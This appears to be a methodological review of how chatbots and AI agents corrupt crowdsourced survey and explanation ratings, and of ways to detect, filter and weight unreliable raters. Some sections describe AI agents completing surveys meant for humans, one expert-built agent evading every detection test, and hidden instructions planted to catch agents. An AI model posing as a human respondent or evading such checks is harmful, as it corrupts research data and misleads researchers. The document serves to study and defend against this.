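*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyzed typing records from 928 participants, all from Prolific, between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text they had probably not written themselves, despite measures to deter this. These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a filter based on correct answers would tend to keep them.

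### Asking people not to, and stopping them

When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to agree not to use AI, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because all four would still have landed in the same group about 12% of the time if the request had no effect.

With copy and paste disabled on Mechanical Turk, the researchers flagged 27.5% of responses as written with a language model. That figure isn't comparable with the 83.7% flagged when pasting was allowed, because their usual signals depended on pasting. Another 29.4% of responses were poor in ways that predate language models, such as answering "yes" to a question that needed a sentence. In addition, 13.7% of responses had no typing record, which was also suspicious. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing people to paste and recording when they do.

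The researchers saw no sign that any participant had used an agent. In February 2026 they ran three commercial agents through the surveys, for a total of 270 runs. Gemini's agent never completed a survey. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Claude's agent refused in all 30 runs and Perplexity's completed seven of 30. Each survey also asked whether the respondent had used AI, and the agents answered "yes" in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. The question is therefore worth including, though these were ordinary commercial products and other agents may behave differently.

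### The dispute over how common this is

Westwood has warned that researchers can no longer trust that survey responses come from real people. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that language models are a problem for surveys but argue that he overstates the threat. Westwood showed that an agent could complete a survey when someone gave it the link. Platforms such as Prolific also check identities and monitor each account's behavior over many studies, and Rothschild and colleagues say that nobody in this debate has shown that an agent can get past these checks for long. They also criticize Westwood for withholding his code, though there is an obvious case for not publishing such a tool. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply.

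Later in 2026, two groups of researchers measured how common agents were. For *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave a survey to 211 people in person and to respondents from seven online sources. They kept the five tests that best separated people from agents, and the most effective one examined typing. In person, 2.4% of people failed at least one test, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch's Connect platform and 41% in a Mechanical Turk sample.

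The 6% of Prolific respondents who were flagged include some people as well as agents. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people everywhere, agents made up about 3.7% of the Prolific sample, and more than a third of the respondents flagged there were human. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was small enough to be chance. One agent, built by an expert who knew all the tests, went undetected, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) find this "not very reassuring" because the cost of running agents has fallen so fast.

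The other measurement, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It found agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less everywhere else. The flagged responses looked more like the work of old scripted bots than of language models. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, but Westwood objects that outsiders can't test it. His objection is fair, but Zhang and colleagues also found that the problem was worst on Mechanical Turk, which has since closed.

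The Prolific-funded study concluded that differences in the quality of human respondents mattered several times more than agents or people using models. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, makes a similar argument in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. His team showed pictures to Mechanical Turk workers with a history of poor data, and 96% used Indian English names such as "brinjal" for eggplant. The team then interviewed suspicious respondents by video and found real people, many with poor English, who were trying to earn money. Those studies ran from 2018 to 2023, so they are weak evidence of what people do with chatbots now, and Litman too has a commercial interest. But even Westwood says the most common form of fraud is probably still people rushing through surveys for money.

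Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who use a model to help with their own answers, so the low figures for agents don't rule out such help in a rating study. It seems more common than agents on Prolific, where Xu and Malkin suspected it in 8% of people in their ordinary survey and the larger study of typing records found about 9%. In an earlier survey that Xu and Malkin cite, 34% of participants said they had used a language model. All these figures come from studies with written answers, and nobody knows how many people ask a chatbot before clicking "yes" or "no".

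### What copied judgements do to explanation ratings

A rater who copies a chatbot's ratings passes both kinds of gold question, takes a plausible amount of time and agrees with everyone else who copies from a similar model. High agreement can therefore mean that the study has collected one model's ratings several times.

Answers copied from a chatbot distort ratings most where people disagree. Suppose careful raters are evenly split on the explanation "The person is bowling, not napping", while a popular chatbot approves of it. With five careful raters, a majority approves half the time. If each rater has a 30% chance of copying the chatbot, a majority approves 76% of the time.

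If a study asks whether people find a model's explanations convincing, ratings copied from a language model partly measure how that language model rates the explanations instead. In the worst case, the rater consults the same model that generated the explanation.

A language model can also influence raters who make the final decision themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labeled text on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. People often adopted the suggestions, and the overall distribution of labels moved toward the model's. Grading models against these labels raised their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 on some labels. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. A rater who reads a chatbot's opinion of an explanation before deciding is in much the same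 position.

### Defences when there is no text to inspect

Prolific's first authenticity check, from May 2025, covers only open-ended questions, so it can't assess a click on "yes". A second, launched in February 2026, works on every question type but looks for automated environments, according to Prolific's *Authenticity checks*. Neither check covers a real person who clicks whatever a chatbot recommends.

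The simplest measures don't intrude on raters' privacy. Researchers can ask raters not to use AI and then ask at the end whether they did, making clear that the answer won't affect their pay. Repeating the request beside the items also seems worthwhile. Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks* reports that reminders within the question cut AI use by 61% in the company's own tests.

Hidden instructions also suit multiple-choice forms. Zhang and colleagues added an invisible instruction, readable only by software, to choose an unlikely option, and this was among their five most effective tests. It is designed to catch agents, so it may miss a person who describes the item to a chatbot. It could also wrongly flag blind participants, because screen readers may read the hidden text aloud, so a study of explanations for blind users should leave it out.

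A researcher could also ask for a one-sentence reason after a few of the ratings and record whether the rater typed or pasted it. This takes more of the rater's time, and a hand-typed reason doesn't prove that the ratings were the rater's own. The effect on privacy depends on what the researcher stores. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* says that logs should hold only information about input patterns, such as typing versus pasting, and never sensitive content. Xu and Malkin also kept the copied and pasted text, and disclosed in the consent form that they would record what participants typed. The text revealed more, including one answer that a participant had pasted along with the words "Ask ChatGPT", but such text can also include private things that people paste by mistake.

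Researchers can also look for copying in the ratings themselves. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to label the items, then measures how far workers' answers still correlate once the model's labels are taken into account. Suppose the model approves 50 explanations. Careful raters will tend to reject some of the same ones, while people who copied the model will show no such pattern. The method needs no correct answers or extra data about the rater, but it does need many ratings of the same items, and the researcher has to guess which models people used. A careful rater who happens to agree with the model could also score low, so a low score is better treated as a reason to look closer than as proof of copying.

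A simpler version uses the disputed explanations that make bad gold questions. The researcher has a few dozen people rate them in person and compares their ratings with the online ones. If the in-person raters split evenly and 90% of the online raters give the same answer, something other than individual judgement may be producing the online agreement. Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest treating unusually similar answers across a whole sample as a warning sign, even when each response looks normal. The comparison can't identify who used a model, and the two groups may differ for other reasons.

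Stronger checks collect more personal information about the rater. CloudResearch's *AI bot threat to survey research* lists government identity documents matched to selfies, device fingerprints, session recordings, and monitoring of mouse movements and typing. Identity checks make it harder to run agents in bulk, but a verified person can still consult a chatbot. The most secure option, according to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), is a live video session in which participants answer aloud. That would be too much work with hundreds of raters, but a researcher with a vetted pool of 28 could have each person rate one batch on video and compare it with their unsupervised work. Some people will refuse to be identified or recorded. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect these to include undocumented workers and political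 minorities, whom online recruitment was especially useful for reaching.

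## Weighting noisy ratings instead of dropping them

Researchers can collect several ratings for each item and give more weight to the more reliable raters, instead of dropping everyone who falls below a pass mark. A rater who is right 70% of the time still provides some information, though much less than one who is right 95% of the time.

### Majority vote

The simplest way to combine ratings is a majority vote, which counts every rater equally. Researchers often use it after dropping some raters. When Strout and colleagues compared highlighted movie reviews, they discarded the answers of workers who missed a gold question. At least two of the remaining workers then had to agree that one set of highlights was better or that the two were equal. Three workers were enough for more than 90% of the 166 reviews, and the rest needed a fourth.

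That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because if three people chose at random among three options, at least two would match 78% of the time. If three workers all pick different options, the fourth has to match one of them and so decides the result alone.

Majority vote works well when raters are about equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. If three raters are each right 87% of the time on a yes/no question, the majority is right 95% of the time. Majority vote does worse when raters differ in accuracy. Suppose two raters who are right 70% of the time say "yes", and one who is right 95% of the time says "no". The majority answer is "yes", but "no" is 78% likely to be correct if both answers were equally likely beforehand.

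### Estimating each rater's errors

To weight votes in this way, a researcher has to know how accurate each rater is, which seems to require the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both from the ratings alone. Their application was patient records, where the true answer may be unavailable. Ipeirotis describes the method in four steps:

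1. Guess the correct answer to each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and estimate each rater's error rates.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the better raters.
4. Go back to step 2 and repeat until the answers stop changing.

In *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, Zheng, Li and colleagues work through a small example of a simpler method that uses the same loop. Three workers judged whether six pairs of product names referred to the same product. In the first round, the majority said "different" for five pairs, and the method resolved a tie on the sixth as "same". Measured against these answers, the workers had made three, two and one mistakes, so the method gave them weights of 0, 0.41 and 1.10. In the second round, the third worker outvoted the other two on a pair that the majority had got wrong, which made all six answers correct.

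But this success depended on how the method resolved the tie. If it had chosen "different", each worker would have had two mistakes, and the loop would have given the third worker the same weight as the others. Six pairs are too few to tell good workers from bad ones.

The Dawid-Skene model also separates a rater's errors by the true answer. For yes/no ratings of explanations, it estimates how often each rater says "yes" to good explanations and how often to bad ones. The probability that the true answer to an item is *k* is then proportional to:

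π(*k*) × θ₁(*k*, *y*₁) × θ₂(*k*, *y*₂) × …

Here π(*k*) is the share of items whose true answer is *k*, *y*₁ is the first rater's answer, and θ₁(*k*, *y*₁) is the probability that this rater gives that answer when the truth is *k*. The researcher calculates this product for "yes" and for "no", then divides each product by the sum of the two.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example that translates easily to explanations. Suppose that 20% of explanations are good, and that two raters say "yes" to one of them and a third says "no":

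| Rater | Says "yes" to a good explanation | Says "yes" to a bad explanation | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Yes |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Yes |
| Third | 90% | 20% | No |

The product for "good" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or 0.00975. For "bad" it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.0768. The explanation therefore has only an 11% chance of being good, although two of the three raters approved it.

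The model can give zero weight to votes from people who always say "yes", because their vote is equally likely whether the explanation is good or bad. Ipeirotis's talk describes a worker who labeled almost every website "G" and is nearly as uninformative. A "G" from that worker multiplies the odds that the site really is G by only 1.008.

Strict raters are more useful than their accuracy suggests. Suppose a rater approves half of the good explanations and 2% of the bad ones. They would fail many gold questions whose correct answer is "yes", so a pass mark might exclude them. But a "yes" from them makes the odds that an explanation is good 25 times higher.

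On real data, the gains over majority vote are worthwhile but uneven. Zheng and colleagues found that Dawid-Skene raised accuracy from 89.7% to 93.7% on a product-matching dataset with three answers per item, and from 93.3% to 96.0% on a dataset with 20. On another dataset, both methods got about 36% right. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators who missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms, including two who were worse than chance. With three labels per item, majority vote was 79.4% accurate and Dawid-Skene 88.1%. When no annotators were worse than chance and the error rate was the same for both answers, the advantage shrank to about three points.

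### Using gold questions as anchors

The ratings alone don't determine whether the Dawid-Skene model's inferred answers are correct or reversed. Swapping "good" and "bad" in those answers and reversing each rater's error rates to match would fit the ratings equally well. Starting from a majority vote usually leads to the correct version, because most raters do better than chance. If too many raters reliably give the wrong answer, perhaps because they misread a scale, the fitting loop can converge to the reversed version.

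Gold questions help prevent this. In the method Zheng and colleagues describe, the researcher keeps the known answers fixed in every round and estimates each rater's errors from the gold questions and the real items together. The researcher can also use gold answers only to set the starting values. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did this with 400 human-labeled items when it combined labels from two language models. Two raters' answers don't contain enough information to estimate everything in the model, so the gold items mattered more there than they would with many raters.

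In Zheng and colleagues' tests, gold questions helped least when each item had 20 answers, because agreement among the raters revealed most of what the gold questions could. Gold questions are more useful with the three to five ratings per item that studies of explanations often collect.

In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu and colleagues compared two methods of using gold questions when workers estimate numbers such as prices. The first scored workers only on the gold questions. The second used their answers to all items and normally needed fewer gold questions. But when the researchers deliberately made the second method assume, wrongly, that workers had no tendency to guess too high or too low, it needed almost half of all questions to be gold and still did much worse than the first. Yes/no ratings are different, but the same problem probably affects them too. Scoring raters on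 the gold questions alone is safer when the researcher doubts the second method's assumptions.

### When many raters share a mistake

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the Dawid-Skene model assumes raters' errors are independent once the true answer is given. The model therefore treats agreement between raters as evidence that they are right. The independence assumption often fails in studies of explanations.

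Suppose five people rate 100 explanations. Three copy their answers from the same chatbot, which is wrong on 20 of the explanations, and the other two rate carefully and are right 90% of the time. The three who copied always form a majority, so the first round treats all of the chatbot's answers as correct. Measured against those answers, the raters who copied are 100% accurate and the careful raters only 74%. The next round gives the copied answers even more weight, and the 20 errors remain.

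*Max-MIG* (2019) uses the example of junior experts who all learned from one senior expert to describe the same problem, and proposes a method that tolerates some shared mistakes. Easy gold questions do little against copying, but they can expose raters who share a misunderstanding, such as judging the label instead of the explanation.

The basic model also assumes that each rater is equally reliable on every item. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives a case where this assumption makes Dawid-Skene worse than majority vote, with one group of workers expert on some items and a second group expert on the rest. A study that mixes legal and medical explanations could have this problem, and estimating reliability separately for each field would be safer.

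Some items are also harder for everyone, and Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) extend the model to allow for this in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*. Estimating difficulty doesn't always help, though. An older method that did so brought no significant improvement in Zheng and colleagues' comparison.

### A Bayesian rule for neuron descriptions

Researchers can also combine ratings without estimating each person's reliability. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested descriptions of neurons with the same task as *Beyond Top Activations*, in which workers select the images that contain a named thing. It then correlated the presence of that thing with the neuron's activity across the whole dataset. A description therefore scores badly if it misses the neuron's weaker responses or fits many images that leave the neuron inactive.

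Most things are rare in a large set of photographs, so even a modest error rate produces more false "yes" answers than true ones. To measure the error rate, the researchers chose five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", and had nine Mechanical Turk workers label each of 300 images. The workers disagreed with the dataset's labels 13% of the time. Some of these disagreements may come from the dataset's labels, since a photograph labeled as something else can also contain a lizard. But the error rate could be higher for less obvious concepts.

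The rule starts with a prior, which is the probability that the concept is present before anyone has rated the image. If the prior is *β*, each rater has error rate *η*, and *a* of *m* raters say "yes", the probability that the concept is present is:

*β*(1 − *η*)ᵃ*η*ᵐ⁻ᵃ / [*β*(1 − *η*)ᵃ*η*ᵐ⁻ᵃ + (1 − *β*)*η*ᵃ(1 − *η*)ᵐ⁻ᵃ]

With an error rate of 13%, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same amount. A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Three "yes" votes raise these to about 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. With two "yes" votes and one "no", the "no" cancels one "yes", and the probability is 6%.

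| Votes | Majority vote | Probability with a 1% prior | Probability with a 30% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three "yes" | Yes | 75% | 99% |
| Two "yes", one "no" | Yes | 6% | 74% |
| One "yes", two "no" | No | 0.2% | 6% |

The prior matters so much because images without the concept far outnumber those with it. Out of 10,000 images, 100 contain the concept, and a majority of three raters correctly says "yes" to about 95 of them. The majority also wrongly says "yes" to about 458 of the other 9,900, so only 17% of its "yes" answers are correct.

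Oikarinen and colleagues used a prior of 1% for every image in one version of the rule. This is probably too low for the images that raters saw, because the researchers deliberately chose ones that were likely to contain the concept. The choice of prior mattered little for their purpose, since the error in the correlation barely changed across the several values they tried. But a researcher who needs a yes/no answer for each image would have to choose the prior more carefully, as the last column of the table shows.

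Researchers should also be careful about treating such outputs as real probabilities. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) compared different methods' confidence scores with how often their answers were right. For majority vote, the average gap was about 12 percentage points across 21 large datasets with human labels. Recalibration reduced it to about 7.

### Where the savings came from

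The 1% prior performed about as well as majority vote in the validation tests. A second version improved more by taking a separate prior for each image from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. This version reached a similar error with about a fifth as many ratings as the other methods. Much of that saving therefore came from adding SigLIP's scores to the ratings.

Choosing which images to show separately cut the cost thirtyfold. Picking images at random wastes most of the ratings, since few images contain the concept. The researchers favored images whose ratings were likely to be informative, judging by the neuron's activity and SigLIP's score, then corrected the calculation for this uneven selection. Together, the two savings cut the estimated cost of the main study from $108,000 to $720. The study covered 1,000 pairs of neurons and descriptions, with 90 images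 per pair and two raters per image.

With only two raters, a strong prior can outweigh both ratings. Oikarinen and colleagues kept SigLIP's prior between 0.1% and 99.9%. If SigLIP fails to recognize an unusual ground beetle and the prior is 0.1%, the rule gives a probability of only 4% even when both raters say the beetle is present. Four raters would all have to say yes to bring it above 50%.

The errors of the model that supplies the prior can thus end up in what looks like a human evaluation, and they may favor some explanations over others. The winning descriptions in the main study came from a method that used SigLIP. They also came first with the 1% prior, so the winner didn't depend on SigLIP's prior. But on one of the two vision models, their lead over the next method grew from 0.028 with the 1% prior to 0.052 with SigLIP's. On the other, the second and third methods swapped places,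 although their scores were close enough for this to be chance.

SigLIP's prior also removes noise that hides true differences, so part of the wider lead may be real, but it is hard to tell how much. Oikarinen and colleagues reported the results with both priors, so readers can see what the choice changed. A researcher who needs a prior from a model should do the same, preferably with a model that was not used to produce the explanations.

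### Choosing between dropping and weighting

Weighting by reliability needs many answers from each rater. Someone who gets 80 of 100 items right probably has a true accuracy between 71% and 87%, using a 95% confidence interval. For someone who gets eight of ten right, the range is 44% to 97%, so the rater could be excellent or clicking at random. Estimating error rates separately for good and bad explanations adds uncertainty because each estimate uses fewer answers. If a batch of ten has two bad explanations, the rater's error rate on bad ones is estimated from two answers.

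More answer options also require more data. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) states that the full Dawid-Skene model often overfits small datasets, meaning it treats chance patterns as real. The model estimates two numbers per rater for yes/no questions, but 12 for a four-option scale. A simpler version uses a single accuracy for each rater, but it can't distinguish people who say "yes" too often from people who make random mistakes.

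Zheng and colleagues found that most workers in real datasets answer only a few items. Passonneau and Carpenter tried to avoid this when they asked Mechanical Turk workers to identify the meanings of words. They offered up to 100 HITs per word and told workers they would get faster with practice. They blocked five of the 228 workers for poor work and later readmitted one, but they kept all five workers' answers because the model could discount them.

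The simulation with 12 annotators was favorable to weighting for the same reason. It had 1,500 items with three labels each, an average of 375 labels per annotator. A study that collects 500 ratings from 50 people has only ten per person, so it makes more sense to drop people who fail the checks and take a majority vote of the rest. If ten people rate 50 explanations each, the simpler version of Dawid-Skene with a few gold questions is worth trying. The full model suits a vetted pool like the one in *ACORN*, with hundreds of ratings per person.

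Dropping can also save money, since the researcher can stop paying for poor work. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) reports that selecting a smaller group of good workers can reduce both the cost and the error rate. Weighting also can't recover missing information. If two of an explanation's three ratings came from random clickers, a perfect model would give both zero weight, leaving one useful rating. The removal rules for fraud and random clicking are therefore still worth applying before weighting the remaining raters.

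Dropping ratings and weighting them can both penalize honest disagreement, but the penalty is harder to see with weighting. The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every item has a true answer, which is reasonable when raters are asked whether a photograph contains a beetle. The question of whether an explanation is satisfying may have no true answer, and the model will then treat a minority's taste as error. If 70% of careful people like an explanation and 30% don't, the 70% figure is the most useful result, and a simple average of the ratings preserves it.

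## What filtering does to agreement and to the scores

Researchers usually judge a filter by whether the remaining raters agree more. Removing raters who click at random raises agreement and widens the measured difference between good and bad explanations. But agreement statistics depend on the share of answers that are "yes" as well as on how carefully people rated, so a low or rising figure can be misleading.

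### Measuring agreement

Two people who answer yes/no questions by flipping coins will agree half the time. Fleiss's kappa corrects for this. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement, the share of rater pairs who gave an explanation the same answer, averaged over all explanations. If *x* of *J* raters say "yes" and the rest say "no", the share for that explanation is [*x*(*x* − 1) + (*J* − *x*)(*J* − *x* − 1)] / [*J*(*J* − 1)]. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, the sum of the squared overall shares of each answer. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less.

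Suppose three raters judge five explanations:

| Explanation | "Yes" | "No" | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| E | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |

Eleven of the 15 pairs agree, so *P*ₒ is 0.733. Nine of the 15 answers are "yes", so *P*ₑ is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. Kappa is therefore 0.213/0.48, or 0.44.

Fleiss's kappa needs the same number of ratings for every explanation, and filtering often leaves some with fewer than others. Alpha is the usual alternative. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that it allows for missing ratings and ordered scales such as 1 to 5. With complete yes/no data, the two statistics are nearly the same. Alpha is 0.48 in the example above, and the difference shrinks as the number of ratings grows. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) warns that alpha can also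 be sensitive to imbalanced data.

### When nearly every answer is "yes"

Now suppose the raters approve more of the explanations, giving them 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 "yes" answers. Eleven of the 15 pairs still agree. But 87% of the answers are "yes", and two people answering at random at that rate would agree 77% of the time, so kappa falls from 0.44 to −0.15.

This happens with real data too. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit to breed. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but 52 of those were "yes", and Cohen's kappa, a similar statistic for two raters, was only 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that the 53 agreements were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

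In *MARCH* (2025), pairs of annotators rating a language model's output agreed 97.8% of the time on each of two questions, but Fleiss's kappa was 0.91 on one and 0.59 on the other. These figures imply that the rarer answer made up about 14% of the ratings on the first question and 3% on the second.

A low kappa is informative even when almost all the explanations are good, because the ratings then contain little evidence that anyone can recognize a bad one. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each answer. For the vets, this was 94% on "yes" and 22% on "no", so they struggled to agree on which dogs were unfit.

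Some researchers report an adjusted kappa, which for two raters and two options is 2*P*ₒ − 1. It was 0.77 for the vets' original data. Adjusted kappa is a bad choice for detecting careless raters, because raters who all say "yes" to everything would score a perfect 1. Ordinary kappa and alpha are undefined in that case, which is harder to mistake for good agreement. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), for example, alpha was undefined for one question because all the annotators had given every reply the same label.

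### How careless raters lower agreement

Suppose a share *c* of the ratings come from careless people who answer without regard to the explanation, but say "yes" as often overall as careful raters do. Two ratings of the same explanation both come from careful people with probability (1 − *c*)². In every other pair, at least one answer is unrelated to the explanation, so the pair agrees only as often as chance predicts. The overall share of "yes" answers, and so *P*ₑ, stays the same. This gives:

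κ in the whole pool = (1 − *c*)² × κ among careful raters

If careful raters have a kappa of 0.5 and 30% of the pool is careless, kappa falls to about 0.25. If the careless raters click at random, requiring everyone to pass four out of five checks cuts the careless share to 7.6% and raises kappa to about 0.43.

The formula assumes that the raters of each explanation are drawn independently from the pool. It also assumes that careless people answer independently of one another and have the same "yes" rate as everyone else. The last assumption is the least realistic. The table shows kappa for a pool with 30% careless raters when it would be 0.5 among careful raters alone:

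| What careless raters do | Careful raters approve 20% | Careful raters approve 50% | Careful raters approve 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "yes" as often as careful raters | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "yes" half the time | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Always say "yes" | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Raters who always answer "yes" distort the ratings most when most explanations are bad, because they then disagree with careful raters on most items. When most explanations are good, their answers usually match those of careful raters, which makes them hard to spot.

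Careless raters who copy their answers from the same chatbot break the independence assumption and can raise kappa instead.

### How careless raters shrink differences

Careless ratings affect scores less than they affect kappa, because kappa compares pairs of ratings and a pair is informative only if both ratings are careful. If a share *c* of raters is careless, the difference in scores between two explanation methods is multiplied by 1 − *c*, while kappa is multiplied by (1 − *c*)². For example, if careful raters would approve one method 20 points more often than the other, a pool with 30% careless raters shows a difference of 14 points. If filtering reduces that share to 7.6%, the difference rises to about 18.5 points.

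Careless raters shrink the difference between the two methods' scores by the same amount whatever their rate of "yes" answers, provided that rate is the same for both methods. Those who always say "yes" also push both scores up.

Careless raters might also treat the two methods differently. Someone who skims may approve whatever looks long and detailed, which would favor the wordier method and could create a difference that careful raters wouldn't see. The calculation also assumes that the filter removes raters at the same rate for both methods. Unequal exclusion can create a difference by itself.

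A researcher who only wants to know which method is better can collect more ratings instead of filtering. Detecting a 14-point difference takes about twice as many ratings as detecting a 20-point one. Filtering with five checks in every ten-item batch takes even more, about 2.4 times as many answers as a fully careful pool would need, because raters spend time on checks and some work is discarded. Spreading the five checks over five batches reduces this to about 1.7 times. But collecting more ratings leaves the estimated difference at 14 points and doesn't correct the scores themselves.

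### A before-and-after case

Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) give the clearest published example in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*. They had modified several models to make their explanations contradict one another less often. To check that the explanations were still as good as before, they had Mechanical Turk workers rate 200 from each model, with three workers per explanation. The workers were asked whether each explanation justified the answer, and chose "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no". All the workers had an approval rate of at least 98% and more than 1,000 accepted HITs.

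The researchers first used the *e-ViL* rating procedure unchanged and found that many workers simply ticked "yes" in most cases. Fleiss's kappa was 0.35 on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and only 0.06 on Cos-E, a commonsense dataset that includes the "cooties" explanation.

The researchers then collected examples whose explanations were clearly good or clearly bad. Each batch of ten contained two of these at random positions, one with the correct answer "yes" and one with "no". They also accepted "weak yes" for "yes" and "weak no" for "no". They discarded the whole batch if either answer was wrong, and repeated the process until they rejected fewer than 15% of batches.

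| Dataset | Kappa without gold questions | Kappa with gold questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cos-E | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| e-SNLI | 0.35 | 0.46 |

The large improvement on Cos-E is consistent with the workers' habit of ticking "yes". After filtering, workers approved about half of the Cos-E explanations and 83% of the e-SNLI ones, so people who approved everything would have disagreed with the other workers more often on Cos-E.

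That is probably not the whole explanation. If the filtered ratings were all careful and the answers are treated as simply yes or no, the rise in kappa on e-SNLI is about what one would expect from removing raters who always answered yes and made up about 21% of the pool. The same share on Cos-E would have lowered kappa only to about 0.22. Lowering it to 0.06 would take about 70%. Perhaps the Cos-E workers were that much worse, or perhaps something else changed between the rounds.

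Jang and colleagues collected new ratings with a different form, quite possibly from different people, rather than calculating kappa on one set of responses with and without the failed batches. Much besides the filtering could therefore have changed. Workers who noticed an obviously bad explanation may have started reading more carefully, in which case the gold questions improved the work as well as filtering it. A better test would separate these two effects by randomly assigning workers to forms with and without gold questions, and calculating kappa for the first group both before and after discarding failed batches.

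The stopping rule is also hard to copy because it can be read in two ways. If the researchers continued until fewer than 15% of new batches failed, the pool must have improved. Assuming careful raters get 95% of checks right, a 15% failure rate would mean that about 8% of raters were clicking at random. But if the researchers continued until fewer than 15% of batches still lacked acceptable answers, any pool would eventually meet the rule. With 30% random clickers, 29% of batches would fail at first, and about 9% would still lack acceptable answers after one round of replacements.

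Jang and colleagues report the models' scores only after filtering, so we can't tell how much filtering changed them. The modified models scored within one to four percentage points of the originals, which supported the claim that their explanations were as good. Filtering matters more than usual when researchers hope to find no difference, because careless raters make all models look alike. Unfiltered ratings would have supported the claim whether or not it was true.

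### A consistency rule

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, used a filter that needs no answer key. They showed 60 Mechanical Turk workers pictures from two versions of an image generator, one given the original prompt and the other given the same words in scrambled order. For each version, workers estimated the chance that it was better than the other. The two estimates should add up to about 100%, so the researchers excluded anyone whose estimates added up to more than 110% in any of four such comparisons.

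The study also excluded people who were not native English speakers or who had submitted the task more than once. After all three rules, 29 of the 60 workers remained. The paper doesn't give a count for each rule, but the language and repeat-submission rules removed 10 of 100 workers in a separate experiment on stories. At that rate, they would have removed about 6 people here, and the consistency rule about 25.

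Filtering increased the measured effect because the remaining workers expressed stronger preferences. The effect favored the unscrambled prompts, as expected, both before and after filtering. But the filtering rule itself caused some of the increase. A worker who gives each version of the prompts a 70% chance of being better has no net preference, and removing such workers will strengthen the average preference in at least one version of the question.

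The rule works well against people who give everything a high number, the equivalent of always answering "yes". Someone who typed random numbers from 0 to 100 would pass all four comparisons about 13% of the time. Someone who typed 50 every time, or 10 every time, would always pass.

Researchers could adapt this check to explanations by asking whether an explanation supports the label and later, for some of the same items, whether it fails to support it. Answering "yes" to both would be a contradiction. The original task involved judging pictures, however, so the 29 raters who passed don't indicate how many raters of explanations would pass.

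### When exclusions change little

Several recent studies report their results with and without the people who failed checks. The closest to explanation rating is Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*. Participants saw charts meant to explain an AI model's predictions, sometimes with a text by a language model that explained the chart. They rated how well they understood the model and how far they trusted it on five-point scales. The table shows how much the text raised the ratings:

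| Sample | People | Gain in understanding | Gain in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, everyone | 128 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Main, passed the checks | 75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Earlier, everyone | 63 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Earlier, passed the checks | 41 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

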